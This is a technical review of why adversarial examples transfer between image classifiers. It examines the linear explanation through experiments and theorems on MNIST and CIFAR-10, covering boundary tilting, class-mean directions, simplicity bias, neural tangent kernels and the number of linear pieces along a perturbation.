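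The SVM's weights were 4° from that difference with the strongest penalty and 83° from it with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With the weakest penalties, training error fell close to zero, but test error rose and the weight vectors looked like random noise. The SVMs with the strongest and weakest penalties were trained on the same digits with the same method, but their weight vectors were at least 78° apart, a cosine of 0.2 or less.

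*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) traced this to the loss function. An SVM's loss penalises an image unless its score is at least 1 on the correct side. The score is the image's distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector.

A strong penalty keeps the weight vector so short that almost every image scores below 1. Every image then contributes to the loss, and training minimises it by making the average distance from the boundary as large as possible. For two classes of equal size, that average is

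½ × (distance between the class means) × cos θ,

where θ is now the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the class means. The SVM therefore lines its weights up with the class means. A weak penalty lets the weight vector grow until only misclassified images matter. The SVM can then reduce its loss by tilting to get a few awkward training images right, and it pays for this with a smaller average distance. How much it tilts depends on the problem. Among pairs of MNIST digits, 7s and 9s are hard to separate and gave strong tilting, while 0s and 1s did not.

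Linear classifiers trained on different large samples should end up with nearly the same weights if they are strongly regularised, because their weights then depend mainly on the class means, which hardly change between samples. A weakly regularised classifier also adjusts its weights to fit the hard images in its own sample, so classifiers trained on different images can end up with different weights. The similarity comes from the regularisation penalty rather than from good generalisation as such.

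The penalty also has to act on the unscaled pixels. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the images of 3s and 7s so that every pixel varied by the same amount, and chose the regularisation strength that gave the best accuracy. The test error was 1.2%, slightly better than without rescaling, but the weights were about 86° from the difference between the class means. Rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly vary, and the SVM relied on them heavily. Such rescaling is a standard step in preparing data, so strongly tilted classifiers can arise unintentionally.

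Demontis and colleagues tested the effect on transfer directly by training strongly and weakly regularised versions of several kinds of classifier, including linear SVMs, logistic regression and ridge regression, to tell MNIST 8s from 9s. They trained the sources on 5,900 images and the targets, which also included neural networks and random forests, on a different 5,900. With the same limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation, adversarial examples made on strongly regularised sources caused more errors on average in the targets than those made on weakly regularised sources. This held for every learning method they compared, and also when the sources were trained on only a fifth of their images.

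Longer perturbations might explain the results of the 2013 experiments, but they cannot explain this one, because every source had the same budget. Demontis and colleagues attributed it to the smoother and more stable functions that regularised models learn. The table of tilted classifiers illustrates the same idea geometrically, since an untilted source is closer to each tilted target than the tilted targets are to one another.

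### What accuracy does guarantee

Accurate linear classifiers may have very different weights and still share an adversarial direction, the difference between the class means. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a linear model, trained on MNIST 3s and 7s, that was 98.2% accurate and whose weight vector had a cosine of 0.55 with this difference. Moving every test digit a distance of 4 towards the other class's mean reduced its accuracy to 39%, though a person could still read the digits. The paper also found that any linear model without a positive cosine with this difference was inaccurate on the task.

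Two linear classifiers can share an adversarial direction even if their weights are not well aligned. Suppose each model's weights have a cosine of 0.55 with the class-mean difference, and the remaining components are unrelated. The cosine between the two weight vectors is then about 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.3. To cross the second model's boundary, a step along the first model's weights must be more than three times the shortest distance to that boundary, while a step along the class-mean difference need be only 1.8 times that distance.

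In an extreme case from the same paper, two models learn from separate sets of pixels. Their weight vectors are at right angles, so an example built specifically to fool one has no effect on the other. An example built on a model that sees all the pixels should still fool both. Two classifiers can therefore share an adversarial direction that can't be found from either one's gradient alone.

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that linear classifiers that fit the same data always share an adversarial direction. They call a direction v adversarial for a classifier at an image if the classifier labels the image correctly but some step along v, however long, changes its answer.

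The basic theorem concerns a set S of labelled images from two classes that a flat boundary can separate. Let w* be the unit-length weight vector of the separating boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest image. Then every linear classifier that separates S will misclassify any image in S that is moved far enough along w* towards the other class.

The proof uses the standard fact that the largest-margin classifier's weight vector w* is a positive multiple of p − q, where p is a weighted average of images from one class and q is a weighted average of images from the other. Any linear classifier that separates S must put p and q on opposite sides of its boundary. Moving from q to p therefore raises its score, so its weights have a positive dot product with w*, and a long enough step along −w* changes its answer.

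Charles and colleagues also bounded the length of the step. If a classifier has margin γ and the largest possible margin is γ*, the proof implies that the cosine between its weights and w* is at least γ/γ*. A tilted classifier has a small margin, so this guarantee weakens as the tilt grows. For each classifier, a step slightly longer than γ* will fool it on at least one image in S.

They then state that one step length works for every image and every separating classifier, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose one class has images at (0, 1) and (10, 1), and the other has one image at (0, −1). The largest-margin boundary is the horizontal axis, with a margin of 1. A boundary through the origin whose weight vector points 89° clockwise from straight up also separates the classes. But the image at (10, 1) must move about 574 units straight down before this classifier misclassifies it.

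### Separate training sets and simple networks

The basic theorem requires both classifiers to separate the same images. A second theorem covers two classifiers trained on separate samples of n images each, drawn independently from the same distribution. It makes three assumptions about the trained classifiers:

- Their weight vectors have a length of at most B. (The images have a length of at most R.)
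- Whether one classifier is right about an image in its own sample is independent of how the other does on its sample.
- Each gives at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its own training images a score of 1 or more on the correct side.

With probability at least 1 − 4/n², there is then one direction, reversed for the second class, that is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

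images from each sample. The argument is that a classifier with bounded weights that does well on its own sample will also do well on the other's. Most images are therefore ones that both classifiers get right. Both classifiers separate those images, so the basic theorem applies to them.

For large n the guarantee covers most of the data, but at ordinary dataset sizes it can cover no images. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.02, the formula gives about 8,386 − 200BR images, which is positive only if BR is below about 42. The theorem also extends to linear classifiers with more than two classes, but it does not determine which wrong class a perturbed image ends up in, so it cannot explain why models often agree on the wrong class.

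Charles and colleagues proved a similar result for a restricted kind of ReLU network. The network has one hidden layer and no negative output weights, and it predicts class +1 when its output exceeds a threshold. Each hidden unit can only raise the output, so the region labeled −1 is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This region is an intersection of half-spaces, each with a flat edge.

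Take one image of each class that all the networks label correctly, and let v point from the −1 image to the +1 image. For each network, the −1 image lies inside the −1 region, and the +1 image lies beyond at least one of the region's flat edges. Any image in the region will therefore cross that edge if it moves far enough along v. So v is adversarial for all the networks at every −1 image that they classify correctly.

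It also works against linear classifiers, since a half-space is convex. The direction w* for linear classifiers does not always work against these networks. Ordinary networks have output weights of both signs, which breaks the convexity that the proof needs. The result also does not cover images of class +1.

The theorems' main weakness as an explanation of transfer is that they concern directions and do not limit the size of the perturbation. In the ReLU case, v is the difference between two real images, so a full step along it can turn one into the other. Even Tanay and Griffin's toy classifier, which has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, satisfies the linear theorem. The theorems still show that fitting the same data forces linear classifiers to share a direction, but the length of the step needed along it depends on how far each classifier has tilted.

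The experiments are closer to real transfer because they did limit the perturbation. Charles and colleagues trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 neural networks on MNIST, each on 10,000 randomly chosen training images. They built adversarial examples on every model with 40 small gradient steps, at maximum-norm budgets from 0.01 to 0.40. Examples built on one SVM often fooled other SVMs, and the same was true of the networks, while random noise had little effect on either. The training sets overlapped, since two random sets of 10,000 from 60,000 images share about 1,700.

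Examples built on networks fooled SVMs much more often than noise did, though less often than examples built on other SVMs. Examples built on SVMs fooled networks only slightly more often than noise did. Charles and colleagues took this as support for their theorem that the linear direction need not carry over to ReLU networks. It also fits poorly with the linear explanation, because a network that closely resembled a linear classifier should have been much easier to fool with that classifier's examples.

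## Do neural networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data?

If neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, they also resemble one another, and their adversarial examples should transfer. Adversarial examples transfer only weakly from linear SVMs to networks, which is evidence against this resemblance, but other evidence is more favourable. The resemblance seems to be substantial for handwritten digits and simple networks, and much weaker for photographs and convolutional networks.

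### The original test on MNIST

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy generated adversarial digits using a deep maxout network and tested them on a shallow softmax model and a shallow RBF network. The softmax model is the reference linear classifier. It computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and picks the digit with the largest sum. The RBF network is far from linear because it responds strongly only near its learned points. Under the linear explanation, the softmax model should repeat the maxout network's mistakes, and the RBF network mostly should not.

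On the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax model gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. When Goodfellow and colleagues counted only the examples that also fooled the model being compared with the maxout network, the figures rose to 84.6% and 54.3%. The RBF network predicted the same class as the softmax model 53.6% of the time.

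Counting only shared errors removes the effect of different error rates, but it also leaves out how often the examples failed to transfer. A model that matches a wrong answer must itself be wrong, so dividing the softmax model's agreement on all examples (54.6%) by its agreement on shared errors (84.6%) gives the share of examples that fooled it, about 65%. The same calculation gives about 29% for the RBF network. Its 54.3% agreement therefore describes fewer than a third of the examples, and these may be the ones whose digits the perturbation damaged most.

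The error rates also depend on how fragile each shallow model is. Direct attacks fooled the softmax model 99.9% of the time and the RBF network 55.4% of the time. If the transfer test used the same budget of 0.25, the maxout network's examples caused about 65% as many errors as a direct attack on the softmax model, and about 53% as many on the RBF network. By that measure, the softmax model resembles the maxout network only slightly more than the RBF network does.

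The experiment also had no baseline for agreement on the wrong class. Two models choosing at random among nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, but real mistakes are not random. A distorted 4 is likely to resemble a 9, whatever the classifier. Models also choose some wrong classes more often than others, regardless of the image. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network pure random noise, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5s and none were 8s. Two models with that skew, answering independently, would agree at least 24% of the time.

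The RBF network can serve as a rough control. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from its 53.6% agreement with the softmax model that it, too, has a strong linear component. But it agreed about equally often with the maxout network, which would also be expected if roughly half of all shared mistakes came from how the digits look. In that case, linear behaviour would account for only the 30 points or so between 54% and the softmax model's 84.6% agreement with maxout.

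The experiment compared one network of each kind on MNIST, a small dataset that favours the hypothesis. Papernot and colleagues used Amazon's service to train a logistic regression model that labelled 92.17% of the test digits correctly, so a network can do most of the task while staying close to a linear model. Linear models do much worse on photographs. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into the first five and the last five, and found that the best linear classifier put about 58% of images in the correct group, where guessing gets 50%.

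### Transfer between different kinds of model

If networks resemble linear classifiers, adversarial examples built on a linear classifier should also fool networks. Papernot and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on MNIST. They trained a convolutional network, a logistic regression model, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same 50,000 images, and also tested an ensemble in which the five models voted. A decision tree classifies an image by yes-or-no tests on single pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier assigns the label of the most similar training image. The researchers used FGSM with ε = 0.25 where they could and scaled the SVM attack to a similar total size, but the perturbations for the decision tree were only about a tenth as large.

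The linear SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples built on logistic regression, which is unsurprising for two linear models trained on the same digits. But the decision tree also misclassified 87.42% of them, and a tree's output is not linear. It stays constant until some pixel crosses a threshold, then jumps. High transfer to a model is therefore not good evidence that the model is linear. Most perturbations of this size may be enough to change a tree's prediction.

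The neural network was the hardest model to fool. Its error rate ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source model, so examples from either linear model fooled it less often than the 49% minimum between the same paper's networks trained on separate data. The two tests used slightly different perturbation budgets (0.25 and 0.3), but the networks in the second test had less training data and shared none of it, which should have made transfer harder.

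Adversarial examples made with logistic regression transferred better than those made with the neural network to every target except neural networks. This fits poorly with the linear explanation, because neural networks appear to share something with one another that they do not share with a linear model.

Some striking evidence for transfer involves only linear models. Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier hosted by Amazon and found from Amazon's documentation that it was a logistic regression model. A logistic regression substitute did better against it than a neural network substitute trained with the same number of queries (87.44%). Google had not disclosed its method, but its classifier was about as accurate as Amazon's, and they suspected that it was also a shallow model.

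Papernot and colleagues trained substitute models to copy other models' answers, starting from 100 images. How often a substitute gives the same label as the model it copies is also a direct but crude measure of resemblance. At best, logistic regression matched a neural network on 69.20% of test digits and another logistic regression model on 84.01%. A neural network copying a neural network reached 89.28%.

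In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested transfer from a network to classifiers that use a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) instead of raw pixels. HOG is an older technique that divides a greyscale image into cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. Its gradients are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not input gradients. Hsain and colleagues built adversarial examples on VGG-16 from CIFAR-10 images and tried eight HOG settings. At ε = 4/255, FGSM examples cut the classifiers' accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. An iterative attack did less damage in all 32 comparisons. They concluded that adversarial vulnerability is "a fundamental property of image classification systems".

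The experiment supports a weaker conclusion because it used altered versions of the images the classifiers were trained on. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images, which gives it an advantage on them that almost any change to an image can remove. The table compares accuracies for the basic HOG setting. The middle column shows cross-validation accuracy, measured on images that each classifier had not trained on.

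| Classifier | Training images, unaltered | New images, unaltered | Training images, after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% |
| Kernel SVM (curved boundary) | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% |

For every classifier except the linear SVM, accuracy on the altered training images was close to accuracy on new, unaltered images. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be the classifiers losing answers they had memorised, and Hsain and colleagues did not run a random-noise control that would settle this. The linear SVM did about as well on new images as on its training images, so the fact that it lost about a third of its accuracy is better evidence of transfer. But this SVM is linear in the edge measurements, not in the pixels, so it is not the reference linear classifier either.

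### Attacking along the difference between class means

A cleaner test leaves out the source model, because an attacker can compute the difference between the class means from the data alone. If a network fails when images move along that difference, it shares an adversarial direction with the linear classifier. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues moved MNIST 3s and 7s towards each other's mean and tested four models, including a linear one that lost most of its accuracy. The step had a Euclidean length of 4, a typical change of 0.14 per pixel, and left a faint trace of the other digit in some images.

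| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Alignment of the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 |

To explain these results, Tramèr and colleagues wrote every model as f(x) = w · φ(x) + b, a linear classifier applied to a vector of features φ(x). The features are the pixels for the linear model, include products of pairs of pixels for the quadratic model, and are the inputs to the last layer for a network. The last column of the table gives the cosine Δ between w and the difference between the two classes' mean features.

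If r is the shift in pixels, the features change by

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = αδ + βδ⊥,

where δ is half the difference between the mean features and δ⊥ is a vector of the same length at right angles to it. So α measures movement between the classes and β measures movement sideways. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the shift fools the model on at least some images if Δ is well above the model's error rate and the average movement towards the wrong class is at least

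1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × (average size of β).

The features must therefore move half the distance between the class means, plus an extra amount to allow for sideways movement. This extra amount grows as the angle between w and δ increases. For the fully connected network, where Δ = 0.68, it is about 0.47 times the average size of β.

The linear, quadratic and fully connected models met this condition, and the fully connected network lost almost as much accuracy as the linear one. The convolutional network did not, and it still classified 76% of the shifted digits correctly. Its final weights had the best alignment of the four, so its nonlinear behavior must come from the earlier layers, which did not turn a shift between the class means in pixels into a similar shift in features.

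Tramèr and colleagues found a similar spread in accuracy on all ten digits. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, the same kind of shift reduced accuracy to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. They also tested DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malware or harmless, using 1,000 yes-or-no features for each app. Changing fewer than 10 features on average reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and from above 94% to 72% for a network.

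These results are good evidence that simple networks share the linear classifier's most obvious weakness. But a perturbation of length 4 is large compared with those in the 2013 experiments, where perturbations tailored to a 100-unit network on the ten-digit task had an average length of about 1.6. Networks are evidently much more fragile in other directions, which an attacker cannot find from the class means.

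### A dataset on which transfer fails

A model can be accurate on the same images without sharing a direction with the linear classifier. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model on the 3s and 7s, and both were more than 98% accurate. Adversarial examples of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then added an XOR artifact, named after the "exclusive or" function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They allowed pixels to take negative values and changed two pixels near the centre of every image so that the two had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

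The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, since it was negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model cannot. If both arrangements of signs are equally common within each class, each pixel averages zero for 3s and for 7s, so weighting it does not help to separate them. The linear model therefore had to keep using the shape of the digit.

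The usual gradient perturbation still fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of one of the two central pixels was enough to fool the quadratic model. (Flipping both, as the paper describes, would leave their product unchanged.) Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

The example refutes the general claim that any two accurate but fragile models for the same task will share adversarial examples. Its implications for neural networks are less clear, because Tramèr and colleagues did not train one on the altered digits. Networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions over complex ones, and might have kept using the digit's shape. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a paper on parity functions (XOR extended to more than two inputs), describes research in which this bias was so strong that transformers failed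 to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets. The XOR artifact contained no noise, however, which should make it easier to learn.

### How much of a network's accuracy a linear classifier explains

Simplicity bias offers a reason why networks might resemble a linear classifier in the first place, and Nakkiran and colleagues measured how far they do. Let F be a network's prediction, L a linear classifier's prediction and Y the correct label. The mutual information I(F; Y) is the number of bits of information that F gives about Y. The conditional version, I(F; Y | L), is the information that F adds for someone who already has L. The difference,

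μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for.

They trained networks on four two-class problems using plain stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows μ as a share of I(F; Y) when the network first did as well as the linear classifier. The last column is a control that replaces the linear classifier with an equally informative one that makes its mistakes at random.

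| Task | Accuracy of the linear classifier | Share it explains | Share the control explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 79% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 75% | 80% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes against last five | 58% | 74% | 2% |
| Artificial data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 74% | 27% |

Early in training, a linear classifier would also have learned most of what a network has learned. This holds even on the hard CIFAR-10 split, where the linear classifier is barely better than guessing. On MNIST, the control explains half of the network's success, so the high figure there is weaker evidence than it looks.

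As training continued, μ levelled off near the linear classifier's own information about the label and stayed there even after the network had fitted every training image. This suggests that networks keep the linear solution, but everything they learn afterwards is non-linear, so the linear classifier explains a shrinking share of what they know about the label. A two-class classifier with 58% accuracy and balanced errors carries only about 0.02 bits of information about the label, while one with 90% accuracy carries about 0.53. Nakkiran and colleagues' 18-layer network exceeded 90% on the hard CIFAR-10 split, so a linear classifier with 58% accuracy can explain at most about 4% of the network's final information about the label. On the MNIST task, a linear classifier with 87% accuracy could still explain nearly half of the information in a network with 99% accuracy.

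A small convolutional network might be a better reference model for photographs. On the same hard split, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers explained 68% to 72% of the 18-layer network's success at the matching stage of its training, while the controls explained 20% to 40%.

All of these measurements use ordinary images, but transfer depends on how models classify altered ones. Nakkiran and colleagues warned that a network can agree with a linear classifier on the data while having a very complex decision boundary. As an illustration, they trained a three-layer network on points lying almost along a line, labelled by a linear rule with 10% of the labels wrong. After a few hundred training steps, a linear classifier still explained the network's predictions on the points well, but the boundary was highly non-linear away from them. Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting explanation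 also relies on the boundary being able to change away from the data with little effect on predictions there.

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and calculated the linear and quadratic functions that best approximated its output on random inputs with the same class means and covariances as the digits. The linear approximation improved for the first few hundred training steps, then got sharply worse from somewhere between steps 500 and 1,000 until about step 4,000. The quadratic approximation hardly changed over that period, and at the end of training it still explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's output.

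Belrose and Rigg then used the linear approximation to attack the network. Because there are ten output classes, the approximation depends on only ten directions in the 784-dimensional image space, and they removed each test image's component along the most important of these. Removing four directions brought the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, though a person could still recognise the digits. So even after the network has become noticeably non-linear, it still relies on the few directions that its linear approximation uses. Unlike a standard attack, this one limits the number of directions rather than the size of the change. The approximation also comes from the network itself, whereas the reference classifier learns from the labels.

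Nobody has made an equally direct measurement on large networks trained on photographs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier measures of simplicity, including the linearity of the decision boundary, need carefully controlled datasets. There is some reason to expect the resemblance to weaken as datasets grow. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between the information needed to describe a model and the information needed to describe the labels it fails to predict. With more data, a complex model's better predictions save more information than its longer description adds, so their theory predicts that networks move from simple features to complex ones as the training set grows. They found the same progression in networks trained on a partly artificial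 benchmark.

### A reference classifier that is not linear

The idea that the training data fix a common reference model does not require that model to be linear in the pixels. If a network is extremely wide and its training steps are tiny, its weights hardly move, and its output is nearly a linear function of the weights, though still a curved function of the image. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used a known formula for the average output of such a network after full training:

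f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

X stands for the training images and Y for their labels. Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two images and depends only on the network's design. Anyone with the training data and the design can therefore calculate the input gradient, and from it an FGSM perturbation, without training a network.

Tsilivis and Kempe compared these perturbations with real ones on wide two-layer networks trained slowly on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 cars and planes. The gradient from the formula was closely aligned with the network's own gradient throughout training. Examples built from the formula reduced the network's accuracy about as much as examples built on the network itself, and eventually to zero. For these networks, the data determine the adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues claimed, but the networks resemble a kernel machine rather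 than a linear classifier.

The formula can also be written as a sum of separate features, which such a network learns in a fixed order. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the features learned first tend to be robust, while many of the later ones help accuracy but fail under small perturbations. The first few features looked similar across seven network designs. If ordinary networks follow a similar order, the simple component that Nakkiran and colleagues found early in training is probably the more robust part of the network, and the smallest adversarial perturbations exploit what the network learns later.

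At the widths and learning rates people use in practice, a neural network's kernel changes substantially during training, so nobody can calculate the final kernel in advance from the data and the network's design.

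## Are networks linear over the distance an attack moves?

The linear explanation requires networks to be locally linear as well as similar to one another. Trained networks respond almost linearly to very small input changes, but ordinary networks deviate considerably from linearity over changes of the size attackers normally use. The networks that stay closest to linear are mostly those trained to resist attack.

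### Two meanings of "linear"

A ReLU unit passes on its input when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. As long as no unit switches, every layer just multiplies and adds, so each class score is exactly w · x + b for some fixed w and b. When a unit switches, w and b change. Any ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with a gradient that is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges.

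The linear explanation needs the network to stay close to a single plane, the tangent plane at the clean image, over the whole perturbation budget. Piecewise linearity does not establish this, because a function with enough linear pieces can closely follow any curve, just as a polygon with many sides can follow a circle. A network can stay close to the tangent plane across hundreds of pieces if they all have nearly the same slope, but it can also move away from the plane with only two pieces if their slopes differ enough.

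The 2014 evidence does not distinguish between these two meanings. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* plots a maxout network's class scores for a handwritten 4, and the plot has straight segments because maxout networks are piecewise linear by design. Long straight stretches far from the image are also unavoidable, because the network has a finite number of linear pieces and a straight line through the input space eventually enters one and stays there. Only the part of the plot within the perturbation budget is relevant to the explanation, and it covers one digit and one network.

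### Very small perturbations

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, ran a better test on every image in the MNIST test set. Their attack stepped along the gradient instead of its sign. They used the gradients at the clean image to predict how fast each class score would change as the perturbation grew, and so how large it must be before a wrong class overtook the right one. If the right class leads by 4 and the attack closes the gap by 2 per unit of length, the predicted size is 2. They compared each prediction with the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. The two agreed closely for images that needed only a small perturbation, and less well for images that needed a larger one.

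They also found indirect signs of linear behaviour in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For very small ε, the share of images that FGSM fooled grew almost in proportion to ε, with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.1 for every model. Linear class scores would produce this pattern, because doubling ε would double the lead of the correct class that the attack can overcome, and about twice as many images have a lead below that level. If the scores changed in proportion to ε², the exponent would be about 2.

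The pattern held only for ε below 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 255. That is a fifth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, and 40 to 80 times smaller than the common budgets of 8 and 16. At 0.2, the attack still lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet models by 10 to 25 percentage points, so many photographs lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to need only the linear approximation. A network that Cubuk and colleagues trained on MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels showed nearly the same growth, with an exponent of 1.2. Linear behaviour at this scale therefore does not depend on learning anything that other models would also learn.

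### Counting the pieces between an image and its adversarial copy

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether networks are linear over the distance a successful attack moves an input. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point on the straight line between two inputs where a network passes from one linear piece to another.

One of their illustrations is a tiny network for loan applications. It takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and computes two outputs:

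- ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3)
- ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

Suppose a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady growth in between. Over those ten years, the input to the first ReLU rises at a constant rate from −1 to 2, and the input to the second falls at a constant rate from 4 to −2. The first unit therefore switches on a third of the way along the line and the second switches off two thirds of the way along, so the network's output along the line has three linear pieces. In general, a unit whose input goes from a to b, with opposite signs, switches at the fraction a/(a − b) of the line.

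In a deeper network, the output of the first layer also moves along a straight line within each piece, so ExactLine can repeat the calculation on each piece for every later layer. The number of pieces could in theory grow very rapidly with depth, but most units never switch along a given line. The algorithm took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, though more than an hour on large ImageNet networks. The adversarial tests used networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The line between an all-black image and a CIFAR-10 photograph still had many pieces, with averages of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 in three convolutional networks.

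*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tests the linear explanation on pairs of images and FGSM copies that the network classified differently. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces on the line between each pair and divided by the line's length, then did the same for random perturbations of equal size. The line to the FGSM copy crossed many pieces, so the network was not linear over that distance, and it usually crossed more than the random line did. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random pieces per unit length was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. The excess was consistent on CIFAR-10, where the middle half of the ratios ran from 1.60 to 2.02, but about a quarter of the MNIST digits showed none.

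Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that a network with many linear pieces could still be close to linear if the pieces had similar slopes. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on each piece along the line, weighting each piece by its length. The mean error was above 250%, and they concluded that this falsified the explanation's fundamental assumption.

### What a one-step attack needs

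Their result does rule out the strict assumption that an image and its adversarial copy lie on the same plane. The 2014 argument can survive with less. When an attacker adds a perturbation η to an image x, the change in the loss L is

L(x + η) − L(x) = the average of η · g along the line from x to x + η,

where g is the input gradient at each point. Only the slope in the direction of η counts. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gradient can change in the other 3,071 without affecting this particular step at all. If the gradient gains a new component at right angles to η and 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, the error is 250% but the slope along η is the same as before.

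The slope along η can also change a lot without stopping the attack. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the sum of the loan network's two outputs. The sum starts at 4, falls to 2 at the first kink and 1 at the second, then rises to 2 at the end of the step. The initial slope predicts a fall to −2, so the sum drops by only a third of the predicted amount, but it still drops. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured only lines on which FGSM had succeeded, so the average slope on every one of them was steep enough for the attack to work.

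Relative error can also overstate nonlinearity when the initial gradient is small. Logistic regression has an exactly linear score, and its loss gradient has size (1 − p) times that of the weights, where p is the probability it gives the correct class. If an attack lowers p from 99% to 50%, the loss gradient grows fiftyfold, an error of 4,900%, but its direction doesn't change. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, so if Sotoudeh and Thakur compared loss gradients, some of the 250% may be growth in size without a change in direction. This objection would not apply if they compared gradients of the class scores.

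Strongly curved networks can also satisfy the weaker assumption that the average slope is positive and large enough, so the success of FGSM is poor evidence that networks are linear. A large number of kinks is equally poor evidence that networks are nonlinear. Comparing the predicted effect with the actual one, as Cubuk and colleagues did, is more informative.

### Networks with random weights

Theorists have proved that untrained networks are nearly linear over the distance needed to fool them. The earliest of these proofs, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, used gradient flow, which amounts to infinitely many tiny steps, so it did not show that one straight step is enough. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* proved this for networks with one hidden layer and presented the result as theoretical confirmation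 of the 2014 hypothesis.

In this argument, the image is scaled to length √n, where n is the number of inputs, so a typical input value is about 1. The network has a single output, whose sign is the predicted class. For random weights, the output and the length of its gradient are both roughly 1, so a step of length about 1 along the gradient can change the sign. For smooth units, the curvature is only about 1/√n, so the gradient hardly changes over that step. The function may become complicated over distances comparable to the length of the image, but the attack moves only about 1/√n of that length.

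ReLU units need a different argument because their gradient jumps whenever they switch on or off. The proof bounds how many units switch, and a rough calculation shows why those switches change the network's gradient only slightly. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units. The image vector has length 55, so a step of length 1 turns it by about 1/55 of a radian. Each unit then has about a 0.6% chance of switching, so about 57 switch along the way. The gradient is a sum of contributions with random signs from about 5,000 active units, so 57 switches change it by only about √(57/5,000), or 11% of its length. This network would fail a test that required the image and its adversarial copy to lie on the same linear piece, even though the tangent plane at the image is still a good approximation.

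A similar estimate for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which is about 6% of the norm of a typical photograph, gives a gradient change of roughly 20%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's figure for trained networks is more than ten times as large. Their networks were deeper and their error measure may differ, but the gap suggests that training adds a lot of curvature near the images.

*A single gradient step* also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. In networks with one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 units, a single gradient step changed the sign of the output for all 10,000 sampled inputs. Deeper networks needed more inputs and units to show the same behavior. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a one-step result for two-layer networks with other activation functions.

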